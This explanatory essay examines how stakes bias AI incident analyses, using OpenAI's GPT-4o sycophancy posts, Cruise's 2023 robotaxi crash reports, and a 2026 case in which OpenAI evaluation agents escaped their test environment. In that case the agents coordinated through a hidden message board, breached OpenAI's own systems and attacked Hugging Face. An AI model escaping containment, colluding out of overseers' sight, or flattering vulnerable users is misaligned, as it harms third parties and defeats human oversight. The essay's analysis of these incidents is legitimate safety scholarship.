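# How reliable are incident analyses of AI harms written by people with stakes in the industry?

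## What an incident analysis is and where a stake can affect it

An incident analysis is a written account of a harmful or nearly harmful event that covers what happened, why, and what should change. Aviation, medicine and heavy industry have long had formal systems for collecting such accounts, but AI is only beginning to get them. When a chatbot or a driverless car harms someone, the explanation usually comes from the company that built the system, a firm that company hired, or outsiders who depend on the company for access. Regulators, courts and other developers act on that explanation, so they need to know how reliable it is.

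The word "incident" has a fairly settled meaning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates legally protected rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard. Hazards include near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

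A stake is anything that the person writing an analysis stands to gain or lose by its conclusion, such as money, equity, a job, legal exposure, access, reputation or a cause. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a stake could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. An engineer who investigates their own employer's product has a conflict of interest even if every line of the report is true. Disclosure tells readers that the conflict exists but does not remove it.

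Bias also differs from honest error in that it consistently favors one side. An investigator with no stake can still misread a log or settle on the wrong cause, but over many cases those mistakes should sometimes be too harsh on the company and sometimes too kind. A biased author need not be lying, and may in good faith stop looking once a comfortable explanation turns up. It is often impossible to tell bias from error in a single report, particularly in AI, where the science of causes is immature.

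### Who writes about AI harms

Company staff write most of the detailed accounts, and their pay, their shares and their employer's legal position may all depend on the conclusion. The sums are large. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over user safety while it was preparing to go public. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* put the company's possible value at nearly $1 trillion. An employee with equity therefore has personal savings at stake when deciding whether a harm came from one bad update or from the way the product makes money.

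A law firm that investigates for a company has a stake in its fee and its relationship with the client, and the client may decide whether anyone writes down the findings. For example, after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then reinstated him, the departing directors insisted on an independent investigation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that nobody ever wrote a report of it. This claim deserves caution because it is third-hand, taken by a litigant from the *New Yorker*, which relied on unnamed sources.

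Investors gain when an account protects the value of their holdings. Outside evaluators, which test or review an AI company's models or conduct, may need that company's money or cooperation for their next project. All of these stakes favour reassuring accounts. Rivals have the opposite incentive because a competitor's scandal can bring them customers, although a rival with the same weakness has reason to keep quiet. State attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies at once, including OpenAI and its main competitors, about flattering and over-agreeable chatbots.

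Victims' lawyers, prosecutors and campaigners have stakes that favour alarm. The *Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Edelson PC wrote for a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe begins its account by claiming that the company designed its model GPT-4o "to never say no". The Tech Justice Law Project, a group that campaigns and litigates, describes the harm to another plaintiff as a foreseeable consequence of the product, not an anomaly. Opponents of a company under suspicion have as much reason to call a failure systemic as the company has to call it isolated. Public prosecutors also have political careers and settlements to consider. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

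Those eight suits also show how stakes can distort a simple count of opinions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so a reader who treats the suits as eight separate analyses is counting one analysis eight times.

### OpenAI's two posts on a flattering chatbot

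In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

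OpenAI then published two explanations in one week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback from users. In it, OpenAI promises better training, more guardrails and a choice of personalities. The post doesn't mention which tests the company had run before launch or whether anyone inside had objected. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called it "relatively thin".

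OpenAI's much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, explains the mechanism. After its initial training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased it further because people tend to reward agreement.

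OpenAI also made two damaging admissions in the longer post. None of its pre-deployment evaluations tested for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. And some of its expert testers had said that the new model "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed that against good results from automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small share of users tries the new version while the rest keep the old one, and decided to launch. OpenAI described the decision as "the wrong call".

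Both findings are statements against interest, meaning that they harm their own author and so are harder to explain by bias. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was delighted with the new post and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. But the admissions did harm OpenAI. Within three months, four former US government technologists had quoted the one about the missing test in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) as part of the basis for their criticism. By October 2026, the states suing OpenAI were similarly citing its admissions about a later and larger incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

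### The six points of influence

A stake can shape an analysis at six stages: reporting, scope, choice of investigator, access to evidence, causal explanation, and wording and release. The GPT-4o posts illustrate each stage, partly because journalists and lawyers later examined the same events.

Somebody has to notice a harm and record it before anyone can analyse it. The April update became an incident because users complained loudly and in public, a route that less visible harms did not have. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They learned that Altman and other leaders had been getting strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. At the time, the company's investigators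 were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Not all of these cases can be attributed to the April update, but a company that is not looking for a kind of harm will not write analyses of it, even if nobody suppresses anything.

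Scope is where the two posts look weakest in hindsight. Both treat the problem as one update, which arrived on 25 April and was gone a few days later. In both, OpenAI told readers that they were now using an earlier and more balanced version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this earlier version, released in late March and known internally as GG, was sycophantic as well. Altman had himself written on the social network X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to GG anyway, and no further, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If this is right, the choice of boundaries turned a problem that lasted for months into one that lasted for days, without a false statement about the days in question. ("More balanced" may even be true, as a comparison with the version that OpenAI withdrew.)

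OpenAI investigated the incident itself. The teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco offices and reviewed the components of the update. The longer post lists only the company as its author. This arrangement had considerable advantages. These teams knew the system best, and they found a plausible cause within days, which no outside body could have done. But they were also colleagues of the people who had approved the launch, and may have been the same people.

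Outsiders could not repeat the work because they had no access to the evidence. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need after an incident with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself: activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools it used. Much of that list also applies to a chatbot. OpenAI published no test scores, reward weights or internal messages. Georgetown Law pointed out that the company gave only high-level summaries of its fixes and did not arrange independent verification. Some outside testing followed in October 2025, when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. The director of the Stanford lab told the *Times* that the newer model was better at detecting mental health problems. This is decent evidence that the product improved, but it doesn't show whether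 OpenAI now blocks a launch when its testers have doubts, as the company promised it would.

Lack of access also weakens analyses by OpenAI's critics. Edelson PC concedes in a footnote that Jane Doe has no direct access to the chat logs of the man who stalked her. The firm reconstructed his conversations from reports he had generated with ChatGPT and sent to her, his own descriptions, and emails. The complaint opens with confident claims about what OpenAI designed GPT-4o to do, but these are inferences from a selection of the model's outputs. Courts can force OpenAI to disclose more. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026, and the National Law Review expects the plaintiffs to demand internal safety evaluations and records of adversarial testing (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In June 2026,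 the states subpoenaed records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged.

An author explaining an incident has discretion over how far back to trace its causes, because every cause has a further cause behind it. OpenAI stopped at the reward signals, the missing test and a misjudged launch decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries went a step further back. Several candidate versions had reached the A/B test, and four employees said that the winner, known as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI's longer post lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests track, but it does not indicate that daily returns helped to pick the winner.

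The suing states go further still. In Bernard and Hendrix's summary, they allege that sycophancy is evidence of a company working to manipulate users and build dependency. The published evidence better fits a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI selected for versions people came back to, and flattery was part of what brought them back. OpenAI may not have wanted the flattery itself. The cause would still be systemic, since a company that keeps selecting for return visits can expect the problem to recur in some form, and here it does matter where OpenAI chose to stop its analysis. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

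A single adverb can change how a company's conduct looks. OpenAI's post, whose title includes the phrase "what we missed", said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before launch. The two accounts may be compatible. Perhaps the channel was informal and testers never recorded the concern on their forms, and the post does acknowledge that the company had discussed the risk "for a while". But OpenAI's wording suggests that it carelessly missed a problem, while the employees' account suggests that it knowingly took a risk, and that difference matters a great deal to lawyers.

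Whoever releases an analysis chooses when to publish it and what to withhold. OpenAI published the fuller account only after critics complained that the earlier one lacked detail. The questions in the Georgetown brief show that the fuller account still left out who had authorised the update, what score a model needed to launch, which internal reports of sycophancy already existed, and whether OpenAI would notify people who had received the distorted answers.

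Later reporting confirmed both of the longer post's admissions. The post's important gaps were the sycophantic fallback version, the role of daily returns and the Slack channel, and filling any of them would have made OpenAI look worse. A stake would produce that pattern, but there are only three gaps, and the post was written in under a week. The evidence for two of the gaps also rests on what employees, some of them anonymous, told a newspaper that has its own stake, having sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles.

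### How much a reader should discount

A small calculation makes the effect of a stake easier to see. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that two authors each report on 200 incidents. In 100 of them the cause is systemic, meaning a flaw in how the company builds or tests its products, and in the other 100 it is isolated. An independent author, who is honest but fallible, writes "isolated error" in 20% of the systemic cases and 80% of the isolated ones. An author with a stake in the industry does so in 60% of the systemic cases and 90% of the isolated ones.

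| Author and verdict | Systemic cases | Isolated cases | Chance that the cause is systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, "isolated error" | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Independent, "systemic fault" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Interested, "isolated error" | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Interested, "systemic fault" | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The last column shows the share of cases with each verdict that were actually systemic. When the interested author's verdict is "isolated error", that share is 60 out of 150, or 40%, twice the share for the independent author. The share is 80% for both authors when the verdict is "systemic fault".

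So a statement against interest can keep its full weight as evidence. The interested author blames the system half as often as the independent one does, whether the cause is systemic or isolated, so a systemic verdict is still four times as likely when the cause is systemic. This result depends on the numbers. Suppose the interested author sometimes confessed to a modest systemic fault to draw attention away from a worse one, and so wrote "systemic fault" in 20 of the isolated cases instead of 10. The chance that the cause was systemic, given that verdict, would then be only 67%. OpenAI's admission that it had no test for sycophancy could in principle be a confession of this kind, since not knowing about a problem is easier to forgive than knowing about it. The admission that it overruled its own testers is much harder to read that way.

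The same arithmetic applies to authors with a stake in raising alarm. If a victims' lawyer writes "systemic fault" in 90% of systemic cases and 60% of isolated ones, the chance of a systemic cause after that verdict is 60%. If the lawyer instead concedes that the error was isolated, the chance drops to 20%, as it would with the independent author. Edelson PC's footnote about the missing chat logs is also a concession against interest, and is stronger evidence than the sentence it qualifies.

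Disclosure has a more limited effect, which is to tell the reader which author wrote the report. A reader who mistakes the interested author for an independent one will read "isolated error" and put the chance of a systemic cause at 20%, when it is really 40%. Disclosure corrects that mistake. But 40% is not far from the 50% the reader started with, and reading more carefully won't improve the estimate, because the interested author writes "isolated error" for 60 systemic cases and 90 isolated ones. A reader who always picks the likelier cause will be correct on 160 of the 200 incidents with the independent author and 130 with the interested one, even with disclosure. The calculation also assumes that disclosing a conflict doesn't change what authors write, which laboratory experiments on advisers give some reason to doubt.

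## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

OpenAI's account of its flattering chatbot is hard to check because the company kept most of the evidence to itself, but car crashes leave more evidence. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The car's cameras recorded the crash, and three government agencies and federal prosecutors later gave their own versions of what Cruise had told them. Cruise (2024) also published two reports it had paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one about how Cruise handled the aftermath, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other about the crash itself. Most of the evidence against the two firms' conclusions comes from their own reports.

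### The crash

At about 9:30 that evening, the empty Cruise car set off from a red light alongside a Nissan with a human driver. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at almost 19 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and a front wheel ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

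The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again within a tenth of a second. The woman was so low and close to the bumper that the car's laser sensors could barely detect her, and its software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over out of traffic, not by making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until the resistance of her body made the wheels turn unevenly and triggered a stop. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

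### What Cruise told each audience

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company started briefing officials the morning after the crash. Contractors in Arizona, who monitored the cars remotely, had connected to this one within seconds, and one later told a Cruise interviewer that you could "see and hear the bumps". At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in the company's emergency Slack channel. By 6:28 staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole incident.

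| Audience | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A 21-second video that stopped at the impact, and a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" | 6 October, when Forbes published a local politician's account |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | A video that cut out before the dragging, then the full video by upload, then a written report that omitted the dragging | On or soon after 3 October, from the uploaded video |
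| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video whose ending is in dispute, with no mention of the dragging | By 16 October, from another agency |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | A phone call with no mention of the dragging | 19 October, when Cruise sent the full video |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times over | 3 October, during the meeting |

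Cruise's treatment of the press is the easiest to judge. When its communications staff drafted the sentence about a complete stop just after midnight, they didn't know about the dragging. By about 7 a.m. their managers knew. The managers discussed a correction, decided against it because they feared more bad coverage, and let staff keep giving reporters the false sentence into the afternoon. One employee wrote that the leadership was leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

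Cruise's dealings with NHTSA were more mixed. While preparing for the meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue", and the team drafted answers in case officials asked about it. At the meeting, the video kept failing over an engineer's home internet connection. The officials did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Several people remembered someone saying that a car should never move with a person trapped beneath it, but nobody pointed out that this car had. In its later consent order, NHTSA confirmed that Cruise sent it the full video that day, before filing the written report. The rules required that report to describe what happened after the crash, but Cruise omitted the dragging from it and from an update a week later. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, in November.

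The DMV and Cruise still disagree about what happened in their meeting. DMV officials said the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full version, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic search of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. A week later the DMV asked in writing for a video with "the nine camera views", which suggests that its officials had seen at least part of the nine-camera version. They probably missed the end, because city officials who watched it that afternoon without glitches noticed the car's second movement and asked about it. The moment was compared to a "jolt of lightning" by a Cruise employee seeing it for the first time.

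Cruise briefed the utilities commission only by phone. In a sworn declaration attached to the commission's case against Cruise (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023), the commission's analyst said the company's representative told her the car had stopped immediately and did not offer her any video. He says he offered it and she declined, and internal messages from before the dispute give him some support. He did not mention the dragging. On 24 October, Cruise said in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The commission considered this misleading, and Cruise later took the post down, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

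### What the two firms found and left out

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended its driverless permits. The firm represented Cruise and GM jointly. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, mainly to find out whether Cruise had misled its regulators. They also looked at what Cruise had told the press.

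Quinn Emanuel was severe about almost everything except intent. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what a regulated company owes the government and the public. More than 200 people passed through a virtual war room that had nobody in charge. The chief legal officer, by his own account, sat through the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The lawyers rejected the staff's defence that the video spoke for itself, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". But they concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead a regulator. (The engineer Dan Luu, who summarised the report, thought that the conduct it condemns was normal for a technology company and probably more open than at most large ones.)

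The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so they heard only one side of the disputed meetings. They also lost witnesses because of their own client's decisions. After Cruise announced on 14 December that it was laying off 24% of its workforce, some contractors who had been at the scene refused to talk. The firm learned of the two remote contractors whose recollections mattered most only after the layoffs, and neither gave an interview. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the investigation never settled exactly what the remote team had seen.

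Exponent finished its analysis on 12 December. Its engineers inspected the car and used data, documents and interviews that Cruise supplied, including Cruise's own analysis of the causes. They found no failed hardware or software component. They attributed the first impact to the Nissan, but said the Cruise car contributed by failing to anticipate that the woman might re-enter its lane. They traced the dragging to the map error and to the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, and acknowledged that an attentive human driver would not have driven on.

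Neither firm assessed whether Cruise had designed, tested and operated its cars safely enough to run them on the road without drivers. Quinn Emanuel left that question to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise but treated Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology as outside its task.

### Could the car have stopped?

Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation, later in the same document, that the Cruise car would have missed her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react. It sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before contact.

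Exponent was probably right that most human drivers would have hit her too, since by its figures people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But faster reactions are one of the main benefits driverless cars are supposed to offer. Cruise dropped even Exponent's hedge when it announced the reports, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her".

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had no outside funding for the work, drew attention to the 0.78-second figure in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He also pointed out that the car had sped up by 8 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. Both firms' summaries left this out. California requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk, so the car may have broken that rule before the Nissan hit anyone.

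Koopman also has a small stake. He had already argued on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), that prudent driving would probably have avoided the impact, which gave him a reason to defend that view. He also had to take his facts from the two commissioned reports, including a heavily redacted Exponent analysis. But the braking calculation is Exponent's, and readers can check the subtraction themselves.

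### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

The best argument for Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent is that Cruise uploaded the video to one agency and played it to three others on the same day, which a company trying to hide the dragging probably wouldn't have done. The firm also reported contrary evidence from two people who had heard that a colleague came out of the DMV meeting relieved, saying something like "we dodged a bullet". The lawyers reasonably answered that the colleague's relief did not prove anyone had planned beforehand to hide the dragging.

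That defence is weaker for the written report to NHTSA. At a meeting that began at 9:05 a.m., the deputy general counsel called the dragging the biggest issue. At 11:30 a paralegal sent her and two others a draft report that did not mention it. The edited draft softened "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting" and added that the pedestrian had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane, but it still did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel put much of the blame on Cruise for leaving such reports to a paralegal with little oversight. Koopman noted, however, that the messages show the deputy general counsel and the communications director approving a draft that omitted the dragging.

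Cruise settled a federal criminal charge in November 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Prosecutors accepted that technical problems had spoiled the video call, and their charge concerned the written report to NHTSA. A company may admit more in such an agreement than a trial would have proved, because it wants to avoid prosecution. Even so, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent, ten months after publishing a report that found no proof of intent.

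Quinn Emanuel's wording on Cruise's intent also shifts. The lawyers wrote in some places that the evidence "does not establish" an intent to mislead, which leaves the question open, but in others that Cruise intended to disclose the facts, which settles it in their client's favour. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) found a similar problem in how the report handled Cruise's dealings with the press. He thought it gave compelling details that Cruise had knowingly misled the public but softened its conclusion.

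### What the reports were worth to Cruise

Cruise needed these documents to have its permit suspension reconsidered. When the DMV suspended the permits, it said it would want, among other things, an analysis of what caused the crash and an explanation of why Cruise had not shared complete data at first. Exponent supplied the analysis, and Quinn Emanuel supplied most of the explanation.

Cruise also used the law firm's report in the utilities commission's case. In its *Motion for Alternative Dispute Resolution*, filed on 5 January 2024, the company asked to settle through mediation and pointed to the findings that its lawyers would soon publish. A judge denied the request a week later, reasoning that Cruise was the only party to the case and would have been negotiating with itself (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). The judge also ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report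 to its settlement request by the end of the month. On 25 January Cruise, already under this order, wrote to its regulators that its board had decided "in full transparency" to release the report.

San Francisco's transport agency wanted the commission to do its own investigation, which might have produced an account like those federal investigators wrote after crashes of Uber and Tesla cars. The commission declined and relied on the report Cruise had paid for (SFist, 2024).

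In June 2024 the commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, when Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million. On 30 September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty under an order that also put Cruise under closer supervision for at least two years (ABC News, 2024). In November, Cruise settled with prosecutors for a $500,000 fine, and they could revive the charge within three years if Cruise broke the agreement. The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman.

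Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for conducting a thorough internal investigation, publishing its findings, and making sure that the employees responsible had left. Courthouse News reported that this cooperation was the reason for Cruise's relatively light punishment. Cruise may therefore have benefited financially from paying Quinn Emanuel to investigate.

### Independence or service to a client?

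Quinn Emanuel's harshness could be a sign of independence. The firm published damaging messages and found that the DMV's complaint was "not without justification". Most criticism of its conclusions depends on facts that its own lawyers uncovered. Few outsiders would have known about the "biggest issue" note if the lawyers had left it out. But the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were already investigating, so the lawyers had reason to expect that such messages would come out anyway.

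The harshness may also have served the firm's clients. By January 2024 the chief executive had resigned, and Cruise had parted with eleven employees involved in the briefings. The firm represented the companies, not those people, and the companies wanted their permits back. Blaming former managers did them little harm and made the problem look fixable, because a company can replace bad leaders much faster than it can redesign a car. Criticism of people who have already left is therefore only weakly against the companies' interest, so it deserves less of the extra weight usually given to statements against interest.

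A better test is how the firms handled findings that would still have hurt their clients in January 2024. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent. Smith observed that it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. GM appears mainly as the owner who urged Cruise to disclose more. Exponent, which Smith described as known for working with defendants, played down its own evidence that the car could have stopped. Neither firm examined whether the cars were ready for the road. All of these choices favoured the clients. There are innocent explanations for each, and the evidence on intent was mixed, but the pattern is easier to explain if the reports were a service to Cruise and GM than if the investigators were indifferent to the outcome.

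Of the six points of influence, reporting mattered most in the first weeks, when Cruise left the dragging out of its filings. After the investigators started work, scope mattered most, because it kept the safety of the cars out of both reports without requiring any false statements. The lawyers had unusually good access, but everyone else had poor access. Cruise waived legal privilege over its in-house lawyers' messages about the accident, but not over its communications with Quinn Emanuel or GM, so outsiders cannot see whether the clients influenced the drafts.

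Koopman recommends assuming that both reports were "crafted to present the most favorable picture possible" for regaining trust. This assumption seems too harsh for their timelines, though it seems right for their conclusions. The prosecutors' account of what Cruise told NHTSA on 3 October closely matches Quinn Emanuel's, even though the prosecutors drew a different conclusion.

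## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

After a serious incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought in two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Cruise had paid both of the firms that explained its crash, but METR and Redwood took no fee. They published under their own names and disclosed the terms of their work, so readers can see fairly precisely what OpenAI controlled.

During an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, AI agents left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

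### Six accounts in six weeks

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and said it did not know which model the system used.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were "a combination of OpenAI models" and had been looking for the solutions to the test. The disclosure went against OpenAI's interest, and it came only a day after the company found the connection. But the connection would have been hard to hide, because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

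OpenAI's post was partly promotional. It quoted Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told the news outlet Straight Arrow that the post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

One sentence in the post made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. After describing how a model had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI later said that the alert its staff received on 19 July concerned its own systems, and that nothing at the time connected it with Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It learned of the connection on 20 July,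 when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) picked this out as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

The post of 21 July also left out a more important fact, which was that the agents had been working together. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had been exchanging messages through a shared internal system, which OpenAI later called a message board. Nor did the post say how many agents there were. According to the company's later report, responders had already identified the message board on 27 June, and on 20 July they were shutting down the parts of the system that the agents used for it. Perhaps OpenAI had not yet grasped how much the message board mattered when it published the post.

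Hugging Face's second account, a technical timeline dated 27 July, reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The IT firm noze compared the published accounts in *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) and found that Hugging Face had described a single agent from a single run. The mistake is understandable, because Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack as its victim. But OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so Hugging Face's account was not entirely separate from OpenAI's, and it still undercounted the attackers by several hundred.

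By then OpenAI was under pressure to release more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" on 25 July. He also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The victim therefore had a stake too, and it may have had reasons both to criticise OpenAI and to avoid offending it, since it was describing the conduct of a company it was asking for help.

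OpenAI updated its post on 28 July. It had originally called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", but now said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on other services, and said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. Eight days later, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that agents had also taken administrator control of a cluster of the company's own computers. OpenAI's July statement about other activity may have covered only harm to other companies, but few readers would have guessed that.

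OpenAI first described the message board in public in its Black Hat talk on 5 August. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that the speakers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced the board back to May and revealed that agents had broken into an internal system before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed that problem in early July. A forty-minute talk is a poor way to publish an incident analysis, and noze pointed out that two news reports of this one dated the earlier break-in differently, one to 26 June and the other to 4–6 July. OpenAI's written report resolved the discrepancy three weeks later. Agents gained control on 26 June, and an outage on 4 July led staff to discover it.

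OpenAI published that 37-page report on 26 August. It contains the most damaging facts in any of the six accounts, including the warnings OpenAI had missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the outage, OpenAI found the break-in, cleaned up and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers four days later.

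OpenAI also published a shorter summary that day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote that they "should have", which is much closer to admitting fault. However, the summary's timeline of sixteen events has no entries between 26 June and 4 July, so it leaves out the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the evaluation continue.

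The sixth account, also from 26 August, is METR and Redwood's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It supplied the missing figures, reporting that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Account | Who attacked | What it added or corrected |
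|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, first notice | An AI agent system, model unknown | The attack itself |
| 21 July | OpenAI, first post | "A combination of OpenAI models", no number | OpenAI's responsibility, and a motive: finding the test solutions |
| 27 July | Hugging Face, technical timeline | One agent from one run | About 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July |
| 5 August | OpenAI, Black Hat talk | A group of cooperating agents | The message board, its origins in May, and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
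| 26 August | OpenAI, 37-page report | Agents running mainly on one internal research model | The warnings of May, 27 June and 5 July |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 91-page report | About 700 agents, out of about 1,200 on the message board | The scale, and a different motive |

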